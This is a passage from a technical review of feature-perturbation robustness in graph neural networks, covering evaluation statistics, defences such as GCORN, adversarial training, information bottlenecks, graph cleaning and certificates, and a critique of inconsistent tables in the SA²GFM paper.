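Few-shot results usually come with a standard deviation. Shi and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.5 to 9.4 points for SA²GFM's node classification accuracy at λ = 0.4, over 20 runs on each of seven graphs. A standard deviation describes how much accuracy varies between runs, which matters to someone who will label five examples per class once and use the result. The standard error of the mean is smaller. It equals s/√n for n independent runs with standard deviation s, so 20 runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points give a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points.

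Checking whether two "±" ranges overlap is a poor way to test for a difference between models. If two models each have a standard deviation of 5.5 over 20 separate runs, a four-point gap between their means is well inside both ranges but exceeds the 95% margin for the difference, about 3.5 points.

If accuracies are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the value estimated from 20 runs. In SA²GFM's results, the standard deviation on one graph falls from 9.4 points at λ = 0.4 to 1.1 at λ = 0.8, which is too large a drop for this uncertainty to explain. Either heavier noise made accuracy vary much less between runs, or something else about the runs differed.

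The spread also mixes several sources of variation, such as the choice of labelled nodes, the noise and the initial weights, and the standard error depends on how they combine. Each average that Wu and colleagues report covers 25 runs but only five trained models. If most of the variation comes from training, the standard error is close to s/√5 rather than s/√25. Using the larger estimate, GIB-Bern's 7.5-point lead over the GCN on Cora at λ = 1.5 still exceeds its margin of error of about 4.5 points. The GCN's 1.8-point lead over RGCN at the same noise level does not exceed its margin of error, but its 6.3-point lead at λ = 0.5 does.

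Repeated runs on one dataset also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the dataset itself. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, which covers few-shot image classification, where researchers typically draw hundreds of small tasks from the same images. Because the tasks reuse images, the usual confidence interval reflects only how results would vary across new tasks drawn from the same data, not across new data from the same source.

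Reusing images across tasks can make the intervals much narrower. On a collection of 840 texture images, two ways of adapting the same pretrained model scored 79.6% ± 0.5 and 76.9% ± 0.6 with reuse, so the first appeared clearly better. When no image could appear in more than one task, they scored 84.0% ± 4.5 and 80.8% ± 5.6, and the intervals overlapped.

Few-shot tests on graphs have the same limitation. Twenty draws of 35 labelled papers from Cora all use one citation network, and most of the query papers are the same each time. An accuracy of 64% on 1,000 test nodes has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points if the nodes are independent, and repeating the test with new noise on the same nodes does not reduce it. Preventing draws from sharing papers would help less than preventing shared images does in image tests, because linked nodes influence one another's predictions even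 when they belong to different draws.

When an optimised attack is run from several random starting points, averaging the results understates what the attacker can do, since an attacker would keep the best attempt. The appropriate figure is the lowest accuracy over the starts on each data split, averaged over splits. Counting a node as wrong if it is misclassified from any start would overstate what the attacker can do, because it combines errors from different altered feature matrices.

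### What a paired comparison adds

Some sets of labelled examples are hard for every model. If two models face the same sets, much of this variation cancels. Let Δ_t be the difference between their accuracies in run t. Its variance is

Var(Δ) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

where a and b are the two models' accuracies. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods over the same image tasks. If two graph models had that correlation and a standard deviation of 5.5 each, the standard deviation of Δ would be 4.4 instead of the 7.8 that separate draws give. Over 20 runs, the 95% margin would shrink from 3.5 points to 2.1.

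Even if the true means differed by four points, with the same correlation, the weaker model would still do better in about 18% of runs.

Lafargue and colleagues also report that, on images of traffic signs, one method was significantly worse in the usual analysis but significantly better in a paired test. Pairing alone cannot change the sign of the difference, because the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means. The two analyses must have used different samples of tasks, so the reversal is a reason to take care in how tasks are drawn as well as to use paired tests.

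For a feature-noise test, pairing means giving each model the same labelled nodes, query nodes and noisy feature matrix. The models can share a noisy matrix only if the noise is added before any preprocessing that differs between them. The paper should report the mean and standard deviation of the paired difference Δ_t, because readers cannot work out the correlation between the two models' results from their separate standard deviations.

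## How defences against feature perturbation work

The most direct defence against changes to X is to limit how far a model's output can move when its features move.

### Limiting sensitivity

Suppose an attacker moves every node's feature vector by at most ε in ℓ2 length. In a GCN layer, each node takes a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours', multiplies it by W and applies ReLU. Multiplying by W stretches a vector by at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W, and ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. After L layers, the change in node v's output therefore satisfies

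‖Δh_v‖ ≤ ε · ŵ_v · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖, with ŵ_v = Σ_u [Âᴸ]_vu

where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix. The factor ŵ_v adds up the weights of all walks of L steps from v. (Abbahaddou and colleagues give the length as L − 1, but each layer adds a step.)

They turn this limit into a bound on expected vulnerability, the probability that a random permitted perturbation moves the output by more than σ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds σ with a probability of at most its mean divided by σ. The mean cannot exceed the largest possible movement, so the probability is at most

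γ = ε · max_v ŵ_v · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ / σ

In the three-node graph from the first section, a two-layer network has ŵ = 1.12 for node a and 0.92 for b and c. The attacker can move a's output by at most 10.1ε if both weight matrices have norm 3, and by at most 1.12ε if both have norm 1.

Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks can do more damage on dense graphs, which contain more walks. But the weight of each walk shrinks as nodes gain neighbours. If every node has the same number of neighbours, ŵ_v is exactly 1, whatever that number is. Larger values occur when some nodes have more neighbours than others. For example, a single layer gives a ŵ_v of about 7 for a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other edges.

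Robustness requires margins between class scores that are large relative to the weight norms, so small weights alone are not enough. Halving the weights of a one-layer GCN halves the bound, but it also halves every class score, so the same perturbations still change the predictions. GCORN, the defence that Abbahaddou and colleagues built on the bound, pushes each weight matrix W towards orthonormality (WᵀW = I). All the singular values of an orthonormal matrix are 1, so an attacker cannot exploit a direction that W amplifies more than the others.

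GCORN keeps an ordinary trainable W and computes a nearly orthonormal version of it in every forward pass. It first rescales W by its largest singular value. In the simplest version, it then repeats the step

W ← W ( I + ½ (I − WᵀW) )

which turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Training can pass gradients through these steps, and their cost depends on the width of the layer, not the size of the graph.

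The theorem in the paper uses the largest absolute row or column sum of W instead of the largest singular value. Orthonormality fixes the largest singular value at 1, but those sums can still reach 4 in a 16 × 16 matrix, so the version derived above fits the defence better.

The table gives accuracy in percent under noise with a standard deviation of 1 and under a gradient-based attack. Parseval regularisation is an older method from computer vision that makes weights nearly orthonormal. CS is a coauthor network, and OGBN-Arxiv is a large citation network.

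| Dataset | Noise: GCN | Noise: Parseval | Noise: GCORN | Gradient: GCN | Gradient: Parseval | Gradient: GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Citeseer | 38.2 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| PubMed | 60.1 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| CS | 69.9 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

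Under the gradient attack, GCORN beats the GCN by an average of 9.1 points. Parseval regularisation, an older method, beats the GCN by an average of 6.6 points, about three-quarters of GCORN's gain.

The bound does not explain GCORN's results under noise. On Cora, the noise added to each node has a length of about 38, while the feature vector of an 18-word paper has a length of only 0.24 if the features were divided by their row sums. A guarantee that the output moves by no more than about 38 is useless when the output is much smaller than that. GCORN's gains under noise were found by experiment, and a stronger attack could reduce them.

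### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the learning process. Its objective is

min_θ max_{δ ∈ B} L( f_θ(A, X + δ), y )

where B is the set of perturbations the budget allows. In each update, the inner step searches for a damaging δ against the current weights θ, usually by projected gradient ascent. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on X + δ. With ten attack steps, an update needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

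FLAG, short for Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs, was an early attempt to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training on node features. One backward pass gives gradients for both the features and the weights. FLAG uses the feature gradients to improve the perturbation δ and accumulates the weight gradients for the next weight update. It mainly aimed to raise clean accuracy by using the perturbed features as extra training data.

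*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found little such benefit. FLAG raised a GCN's accuracy on clean data from 87.3% to 87.5% on Cora but lowered it from 76.7% to 75.5% on Citeseer. FLAG ran out of memory on Penn94, a social network.

Their own method, PerturbEmbedding, perturbs the hidden vectors instead of the features. Before the nonlinear function, a GCN layer gives

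Â(X + δ)W = ÂXW + ÂδW

so every feature perturbation is equivalent to some perturbation of the hidden vectors. The converse is false. In a triangle of three linked nodes, each node averages the same three feature vectors, so a feature attack must shift all three first-layer vectors by the same amount. PerturbEmbedding can push them apart, which means it may train the model against attacks that no change to X could produce.

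PerturbEmbedding has a random version and an adversarial version, in which a second network learns to generate harmful perturbations. The paper calls these "non-targeted" and "targeted" because only the adversarial version uses labels. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, the random version had higher clean accuracy in 11 and the adversarial version in 10. The paper's comparisons with FLAG and other methods list the better version for each dataset, which gives PerturbEmbedding an advantage. The robustness tests change only edges, so they don't show whether the method protects against feature attacks.

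*Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (Zhang, Jiang and Tang, 2026) applies adversarial training to a frozen pretrained model, using a method called AGP. The model is a five-layer GNN pretrained on two million unlabelled molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. To adapt it to a new task, such as predicting toxicity, AGP trains a classifier and, at the input of each layer, a small prompt module. The module computes a vector from each node's current representation and adds it to that representation. AGP trains 2.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, which updates the whole network.

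AGP uses the same min-max objective, except that it minimises over the prompts and the attacker may also change edges. It trains on clean graphs for 30 epochs before the attacks begin. Each later update lowers a weighted sum of the loss on the attacked graph, the loss on the clean graph and a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions.

The table shows ROC-AUC averaged over six molecular datasets. ROC-AUC is the percent chance that the model ranks a random positive molecule above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50.

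| Method | Clean | Feature attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 70.5 | 62.8 | 7.6 |
| GPF, an ordinary graph prompt | 69.9 | 57.8 | 12.0 |
| AdapterGNN, small added modules | 70.6 | 62.5 | 8.2 |
| AGP, prompt at the first layer only | 71.3 | 65.1 | 6.2 |
| AGP, prompts at every layer | 72.1 | 68.3 | 3.8 |

AGP has the best score in both conditions. In an ablation on BACE, a seventh dataset, training on the clean loss alone gave a score of 54.5 under attack. Adding the adversarial loss raised it to 72.7, and adding the disagreement penalty as well raised it to 78.1.

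The feature attack in these tests was much weaker than its ℓ∞ limit of 0.8 suggests. It started from uniform random noise between −0.8 and 0.8, then took ten sign steps of 0.01 (0.005 on two datasets), so optimisation could move each entry by at most 0.1 from its random starting point. The perturbation was therefore mostly random noise. With larger steps, the attack could have moved every entry by the full 0.8 in the harmful direction.

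AGP was also trained against attacks of this kind, while the other methods were trained only on clean graphs. Training the same prompts on purely random noise would show how much of the gain depends on searching for harmful perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any feature perturbation E there is a prompt, −E, that cancels it. This result alone offers no protection, because the attacker chooses E after the prompt module has been trained, and the module receives only the sum X + E. It can subtract E only if it can distinguish E from the original features X.

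### Compression

A model might also resist perturbation by discarding information it does not need. The information bottleneck method looks for a representation Z of the data D = (A, X) that minimises

−I(Y; Z) + β I(D; Z)

where Y is the labels. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information about the labels, and the second charges a price β for everything Z retains from the graph. On Cora, the word "show" appears in papers on every topic, so retaining it would cost something and improve nothing. A word like "bayesian" helps to identify the topic and may be worth its price.

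Wu and colleagues cannot compute these quantities exactly, so they optimise bounds on them. For each node, the network outputs a mean and a variance, and draws Z from that Gaussian distribution. The cost of the features is the average log-ratio between this distribution and a reference distribution shared by all nodes. If the reference is a standard normal distribution, a one-dimensional Z with mean μ and standard deviation s costs

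½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is 3.8 for a precise value (μ = 2, s = 0.1) and 2 for a vague one (μ = 2, s = 1). Training therefore favours vague representations where precision does not help, and the classifier learns to tolerate the variation. A perturbation that moves μ by much less than s should rarely change the prediction.

The method (GIB) applies a similar penalty to the links. It samples each node's neighbours with probabilities based on attention weights, and penalises distributions that differ from a fixed reference. Wu and colleagues also tested models that compress only the structure (AIB), so comparing them with GIB shows what compressing the features adds. The table gives accuracy in percent under random feature noise at λ = 1.5. All the compressed models build on GAT, and "Cat" and "Bern" are the two ways of sampling neighbours.

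| Model | Cora | PubMed | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 29.8 | 43.7 | 33.8 |
| AIB-Cat, structure only | 38.4 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| GIB-Cat, structure and features | 37.5 | 51.5 | 34.8 |
| AIB-Bern, structure only | 37.1 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| GIB-Bern, structure and features | 38.9 | 48.2 | 46.1 |

On Cora, compressing the structure accounts for nearly all of the gain, even though the noise affects only the features. One possible reason is that these models can draw on nodes two steps away in a single layer, and combining more nodes cancels more noise. Compressing the features clearly helps on PubMed, but in only one of the two versions on Citeseer. RGCN, which Wu and colleagues describe as having essentially the feature term without the structural one, did worse than a plain GCN on all three datasets at every noise level.

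An optimised attack is harder to defend against than random noise. Compression removes features that do little to predict the label, but an attacker can usually change a prediction most by altering the features that predict it well. If the attacker replaces the topic words in a Cora paper, the bottleneck will treat the new words as useful information. Random noise spreads its effect over all 1,433 entries of the feature vector, most of which the model can ignore, so the noise test favours this defence.

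### Cleaning the graph

Cleaning methods try to repair an attacked graph before a model uses it. Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *TopFeaRe*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, treat the graph as a dynamical system and look for a stable state to which it returns after a disturbance. In practice, their method deletes edges:

1. Score the similarity of linked nodes. The overlap between their two-step neighbourhoods has a weight of 0.3, and the cosine similarity of their feature vectors has a weight of 0.7.
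2. Delete the edge with the lowest score.
3. Check two measures of connection strength, one for structure and one for features. Restore the edge if neither has risen.
4. Repeat until a chosen share of the edges remains.

The third step applies the theory, but taken literally, its formulas make the check depend only on the features. The structural measure adds up 1/K over a node's K neighbours, so it always equals 1 and cannot rise. The feature measure is K/F, where F is the total feature difference between the node and its neighbours. Deleting a neighbour raises this measure exactly when that neighbour's features differ from the node's more than the average neighbour's do.

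TopFeaRe works well against edge attacks. After Metattack, a poisoning attack, changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, cleaning the graph raised a GCN's accuracy from 56.7% to 79.2%. It raised the accuracy of HANG, a GNN designed for robustness, from 77.4% to 79.7%.

The three non-targeted attacks change edges but not features, and the paper states their strength as a share of edges. The remaining test uses Nettack, which can edit both features and edges, but the paper does not report their effects separately. One experiment compares "feature" and "topology" versions of TopFeaRe, which reach accuracies of 63.1% and 64.2% in the case above. Those labels refer to the information that guides the deletions, not to what the attacker changed.

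### Why edge defences need not help

TopFeaRe, like GCNJaccard, leaves the feature matrix X unchanged and uses it to identify bad edges. This makes sense against an attacker who adds edges between dissimilar nodes. If the attacker changes the features instead, the edges are genuine and the defence uses corrupted features to decide which ones to delete.

For example, two Cora papers with 18 words each, six of them shared, have a cosine similarity of 6/18, or 0.33. Adding Gaussian noise at λ = 0.4 to both raw feature vectors leaves the expected dot product at 6 but raises the squared length of each vector from 18 to about 247. The similarity falls to about 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Under the same noise, two papers with no words in common would have an average similarity of 0, with almost the same spread. A cleaner that ranks edges by feature similarity can therefore barely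 distinguish good edges from bad ones.

Deleting edges would not restore a node's altered features, even if the original similarities were known perfectly. It could make the prediction worse, because averaging over fewer neighbours removes less noise. In the noise test of Wu and colleagues, GCNJaccard performed about as well as a plain GCN. On Cora, GCNJaccard scored 61.1% and the GCN 64.0% at λ = 0.5, while at λ = 1.5 they scored 31.8% and 31.4%. On PubMed and Citeseer, GCNJaccard scored higher at every noise level, but by less than two percentage points.

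GCN-SVD, another edge defence, replaces the adjacency matrix A with a low-rank approximation. Attacks on edges tend to raise the rank of A, and the approximation removes some of this change. A feature attack leaves A unchanged, so the approximation removes none of the perturbation.

Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes can still help when an attacker alters only a few nodes. If the altered features differ enough from those of neighbouring nodes, cutting the edges stops the perturbation from spreading, although the altered nodes remain exposed. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose features similar enough to keep the edges, or make unaltered neighbours appear dissimilar so that the defence cuts useful edges.

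To handle abnormal features, AirGNN adapts how message passing combines a node's own features with its neighbours'. In the tests by Abbahaddou and colleagues, it was more accurate than the GCN under the gradient-based feature attack on Cora (68.2% against 54.1%) but less accurate on OGBN-Arxiv (55.7% against 67.5%).

### Certificates from relaxation and exact search

A better attack might still defeat any of these defences. A certificate rules this out for a node by showing that its margin stays positive even under the worst permitted change.

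Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, certify nodes against changes to 0/1 features, with one limit on the changes per node and another on the total. Checking every combination of flips would take far too long, so they use a convex relaxation, a larger set of possibilities over which it is easy to compute a lower bound on the margin. In this set, features may take fractional values, and the output of each hidden unit may lie anywhere in a triangle around the ReLU curve. If the margin stays positive over the larger set, it also stays positive over the real one. They can also train a model to increase the lower bound, which makes more nodes certifiable.

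The relaxation can fail to certify robust predictions because the larger set includes situations that cannot occur. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), the margin is 0.4 plus the first output minus the second, and permitted changes can move x between −1 and 1. The true margin is always 0.4 because the two outputs are equal. But the relaxation treats the units separately and, at x = 0, allows each output to take any value from 0 to 0.5. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the relaxation cannot certify the prediction, even though no permitted change can alter it.

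*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) avoids this gap by computing the true worst-case margin of a target node under changes to features, edges or both. Its tests include Cora, Citeseer and two fraud datasets.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes a verifier that follows the whole set of permitted inputs through the GNN. An ℓ∞ limit on feature changes defines this set. For classification, the verifier checks that every resulting output still ranks the predicted class first. The test data are small graphs: three power networks (the largest has 118 nodes) and two collections of biological graphs.

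Certificates for single nodes also apply to non-targeted attacks. If each of 600 correct predictions holds for every permitted X′, all 600 hold for whichever X′ the attacker picks. The number of correct predictions that survive any one attack may be higher, because the attacker may need a different X′ to change each of the remaining predictions. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt et al., 2021) accounts for this by bounding how many predictions a single perturbation can change.

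### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a model without analysing its layers. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this smoothed model, not to the original.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, let p be the probability that the original model returns the winning class. The smoothed prediction cannot change if the total ℓ2 length of the attacker's change to X is less than

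R = τ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning class from the rest. Moving the input a distance r straight towards this boundary lowers the winning probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/τ). This stays above one half as long as r is below R.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and the winning class appears in 920 of 1,000 noisy runs. The 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is about 0.89. Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, so R is about 0.5 × 1.23, or 0.61.

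On Cora's raw features, this noise is the same as the random feature noise at λ = 0.5 and has a length of about 19 per node. Good performance under it guarantees robustness only to chosen changes of length up to 0.61, which is too short to cover one added word, of length 1. Certifying one word at this noise level would require p to exceed about 97.7%, but the GCN in the noise test was right only 64% of the time, averaged over Cora's test papers. A noise test can therefore support a claim about optimised attacks, but only for a budget far smaller than the length of the noise.

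For 0/1 features, Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020) developed sparse smoothing, which adds words with one probability and deletes them with another. Separate probabilities matter because Cora's word features are so sparse that using the same probability for both would add far more words than it removed.

A version that only deletes words gives certificates simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose smoothing deletes each word with probability q = 0.8, and the model returns the winning class with probability p = 0.9. If an attacker adds r words, smoothing deletes them all with probability qʳ, and the model then faces the same distribution of inputs as before the attack. The winning probability is therefore at least

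qʳ · p

This is 0.58 for two added words and 0.46 for three, so the certificate covers two. If the attacker deletes r words instead, the winning probability is at least

(p − 1 + qʳ) / qʳ

This is 0.52 for seven deletions and 0.40 for eight, so the certificate covers seven. Both numbers are totals over the whole graph. To achieve them, the model must be right 90% of the time when an average paper keeps fewer than four of its words, so stronger smoothing tends to reduce clean accuracy.

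Abbahaddou and colleagues used sparse smoothing to compare GCORN with a GCN on Cora. GCORN had higher certified accuracy for every tested combination of added and deleted words. This is stronger evidence for the defence than its score against any one attack, because the certificates cover every change within the stated limits.

RobustCRF, described in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, also uses inputs close to the one the model receives. It adjusts a trained model's outputs on the assumption that similar graphs should get similar predictions. Like smoothing, it works at inference and needs no change to the architecture, but it is meant to correct predictions rather than certify them.

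### Certificates from voting

Other certificates assume a limit on how many nodes the attacker alters, but not on how much their features change. *AGNNCert* (2025) uses a hash function to divide the graph into subgraphs, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. This division limits how many votes each alteration can affect.

Suppose 45 of 60 subgraphs vote for one class and 10 for the runner-up, and each altered node can affect only one vote. Changing a vote from the first class to the runner-up reduces the lead of 35 by two. After 17 altered nodes the lead is still at least one, so the prediction is certain to hold, whatever the new features are.

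AGNNCert has two versions. One divides the graph by edges, so altering a node's features can affect the votes of several subgraphs through its edges. The other divides by nodes and gives stronger guarantees against feature changes. On node-classification datasets, it tolerated up to 200 altered edges and nodes in total.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to changes made before training. Its defence tolerated up to 25 changes in node classification. Using more subgraphs can increase the number of changes certified, but it reduces clean accuracy because each classifier uses less of the graph.

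These guarantees fit the case of the fraud ring, which controls a few accounts and can write anything in their profiles. They don't protect against a small change to every node, because that can affect every vote. A norm-based certificate can cover slight changes to all the features, but a single completely rewritten profile may exceed its radius.

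## Pretrained and standard models under random feature noise

To test SA²GFM, Shi and colleagues compared pretrained graph models with a GCN and a GAT trained from scratch. They report that with random feature noise at λ = 0.4, SA²GFM classified 60.0% of PubMed's query papers correctly, against 44.6% for the GCN and 43.9% for the GAT. Resistance to noise could explain this large gap, but the pretrained model may also be better at learning from five labels per class.

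### How SA²GFM and MDGFM work

SA²GFM starts from the design described earlier, with frozen encoders, a learnable prompt and class prototypes. It adds four components meant to make it more robust.

Structure prompts describe each node's position in the graph in words. To write them, SA²GFM divides the graph into clusters C₁, …, C_K by minimising a structural entropy,

H = −Σ_k (Vol(C_k)/Vol(G)) · log(Vol(C_k)/Vol(G))

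where Vol adds up the number of neighbours of every node in a cluster or in the whole graph G. (As printed, the formula is lowest when a single cluster contains every node, so the working method presumably uses a fuller version.) A short sentence then states which cluster a node belongs to and which other nodes share it. The language model BERT encodes this sentence to produce the text-based block of the model's input.

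The pretraining objective includes an information bottleneck with the same Gaussian penalty as GIB, the compression method of Wu and colleagues. Pretraining uses no labels, so the objective replaces GIB's label term with similarity between partner nodes.

Expert routing combines several encoders, one for each source graph. A small network compares the average embedding of the support set with an average for each source, and sets weights α that sum to 1:

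Z = Σ_i α_i Z_i + α_null Z_null

Z_i holds the embeddings from source encoder i. Z_null comes from a "null expert", a shallow GCN trained only on the target graph. If no source resembles the target, the router can shift most of the weight to this GCN, so SA²GFM contains a version of the standard model it is compared with.

Structure refinement changes the graph's edges. Within each cluster, the model uses attention to weight every pair of nodes and mixes these weights with the original edges. Between clusters, it weakens edges whose endpoints have little influence on each other along short paths. Shi and colleagues designed this step to counter bad edges, but a node that draws on more neighbours also averages out more random feature noise.

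MDGFM, the strongest baseline in the test, also revises the edges. According to Shi and colleagues, it learns a cleaner set of edges for each graph and aligns the features of different source graphs using learnable vectors called domain tokens. They class it as the only baseline built for robustness.

### The test

The experiments use seven graphs in the five-shot setting, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

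| Graph | Nodes | Neighbours per node | Classes | Support nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 4.0 | 7 | 35 |
| CiteSeer | 3,186 | 2.6 | 6 | 30 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 4.5 | 3 | 15 |
| ogbn-arXiv | 169,343 | 13.8 | 40 | 200 |
| ogbn-Tech | 47,428 | 87.6 | 3 | 15 |
| ogbn-Home | 9,790 | 26.9 | 5 | 25 |
| Wiki-CS | 11,701 | 36.9 | 10 | 50 |

The first four are citation networks. In ogbn-Tech and ogbn-Home, the nodes are Amazon products and the edges join products that people buy together. The pretraining graphs never include the target. For PubMed, for example, they are Cora, CiteSeer, ogbn-Home and Wiki-CS.

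Besides the GCN, the GAT and MDGFM, there are six baselines. DGI, GraphCL and GraphPrompt pretrain within a single domain, while MDGPT, GCOPE and GraphBridge pretrain across several. (The appendix describes GraphBridge partly in terms it uses elsewhere for BRIDGE, a different model, so it is unclear which of the two the experiments used.)

The noise goes only into the support set, which on PubMed is 15 of 19,717 rows of X. Message passing dilutes the noise further, because a support node's neighbours are nearly all clean. If all nodes had the average number of neighbours, a support node's own features would have a weight of about 18% in one GCN layer on PubMed and under 3% on Wiki-CS.

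### Accuracy at λ = 0.4

The main node-classification table covers four of the seven graphs. The figures are accuracy in percent, and the last column is their mean.

| Model | PubMed | ogbn-Home | Wiki-CS | ogbn-arXiv | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 44.6 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| GAT | 43.9 | 43.9 | 37.1 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| DGI | 46.7 | 48.7 | 45.6 | 39.3 | 45.1 |
| GraphCL | 54.9 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 38.8 | 46.1 |
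| GraphPrompt | 47.8 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| MDGPT | 48.6 | 59.3 | 42.1 | 42.5 | 48.1 |
| GCOPE | 53.2 | 57.0 | 46.6 | 48.7 | 51.4 |
| GraphBridge | 51.1 | 63.0 | 50.1 | 46.5 | 52.7 |
| MDGFM | 57.3 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| SA²GFM | 60.0 | 68.9 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 60.7 |

SA²GFM leads the GCN by 19.4 points on average, far more than the variation between runs could explain. Its lead over MDGFM, 2.8 points on average, is much less certain. On individual graphs that lead ranges from 2.0 to 3.9 points, always within the 95% margin of error for 20 independent runs, and the average only just exceeds its own margin of about 2.5 points. Shi and colleagues report that SA²GFM improves on the runner-up by an average of 5.9% across both noise and targeted attacks. That must be a relative figure, because the average gap in their table is 3.1 percentage points.

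### Tables that contradict each other

An appendix table captioned as the same test, node classification under feature noise at λ = 0.4, gives SA²GFM 68.8% on PubMed instead of 60.0%, but the caption is almost certainly wrong. The table has the same entries as another in Shi and colleagues' appendix, captioned as graph classification under a targeted evasion attack with three changes. (In graph classification, the model labels a small subgraph cut out around a node.) The columns for Cora, ogbn-Tech, Wiki-CS and ogbn-arXiv also match the main text's results for that attack to within 0.1 points.

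Cora, CiteSeer and ogbn-Tech therefore have no usable table of node-classification accuracy at λ = 0.4. The standard deviations of 1.5 to 9.4 points under the wrong caption do not apply to the noise test. In the main table, SA²GFM's standard deviations under feature noise are 5.2 to 7.3 points.

The graph-classification results cannot show how much damage feature noise does, because either the main text or the appendix has the labels for feature noise and structure noise swapped. The appendix's table for feature noise at λ = 0.4 contains the results that the main text lists as structure noise, and its table for structure noise contains those that the main text lists as feature noise.

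The appendix also has errors outside the noise tests. Its table for node classification under evasion with two changes is nearly identical to its table for graph classification under poisoning with two changes. Its text also gives SA²GFM 53.2% on ogbn-arXiv with 80% of edges removed, but the table it refers to gives 54.9%.

The node-classification table for feature noise at λ = 0.8 has no counterpart in the main text, so it cannot be checked directly, but it is consistent with the main table. Ten models and four graphs appear in both tables, and accuracy is lower at the higher noise level in 38 of the 40 model-graph pairs.

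### What doubling the noise costs

The next table compares the two noise levels on the four shared graphs. The last column is the chance-corrected retention score averaged over the four graphs, with uniform guessing as the baseline and accuracy at λ = 0.4 as the starting point.

| Model | Mean at λ = 0.4 | Mean at λ = 0.8 | Points lost | Relative drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 41.3% | 37.4% | 3.9 | 9.4% | 0.83 |
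| GAT | 41.5% | 38.5% | 3.0 | 7.2% | 0.85 |
| MDGFM | 57.9% | 55.1% | 2.8 | 4.8% | 0.93 |
| SA²GFM | 60.7% | 57.6% | 3.1 | 5.0% | 0.93 |

In the table, SA²GFM's lead over the GCN grows from 19.4 to 20.2 points as the noise increases, but its lead over the GAT stays at 19.2 points and its lead over MDGFM narrows from 2.8 to 2.6. Shi and colleagues conclude that SA²GFM declines more slowly than its rivals and that its lead widens as the noise grows, but these results support that only in the comparison with the GCN.

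The relative measures give the claim more support. The standard models start much closer to chance, so a drop of three or four points removes a larger share of their margin over chance. On PubMed, where guessing gives 33.3%, the GCN falls from 44.6% to 42.3% and loses a fifth of that margin. SA²GFM falls from 60.0% to 57.1% and loses about a ninth. By this measure, both robust pretrained models lose less than the standard ones, but SA²GFM has no advantage over MDGFM.

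At λ = 0.8, SA²GFM has the highest accuracy on all seven graphs, but its average lead over MDGFM is only 2.0 points. Shi and colleagues single out its lead on ogbn-Tech, 77.9% to 75.8%, as significant. MDGFM's standard deviation there is 12.8 points, so the margin of error for the 2.1-point difference is almost six points.

SA²GFM loses 2.9 points on PubMed and 3.1 on each of the other three graphs. These losses are oddly similar, given that a support node on Wiki-CS has eight times as many neighbours to dilute the noise. The standard deviation on ogbn-arXiv also falls from 7.3 points to 1.1 when the noise doubles. Perhaps the noise reached more of the input than the support rows, or the runs at the two noise levels differed in some other way.

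The mislabelled table would have given very different results. With the noise doubled, SA²GFM would appear to lose 11.7 points on PubMed, and the GCN would appear to become more accurate on ogbn-arXiv.

### Masked and shuffled features

Two papers from May 2026 corrupt the features of a target graph in other ways. Liu, Ding and Xie's R-GFM takes neighbourhoods of several sizes around each node and treats each neighbourhood as a node in a small "graph of graphs". It processes this graph with several encoders, each using a space with a different curvature.

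In Liu and colleagues' masking test, which set half of the nodes' feature vectors to zero, R-GFM scored 46.84% and the best baseline scored 41.78%. The text does not name the graph or graphs used.

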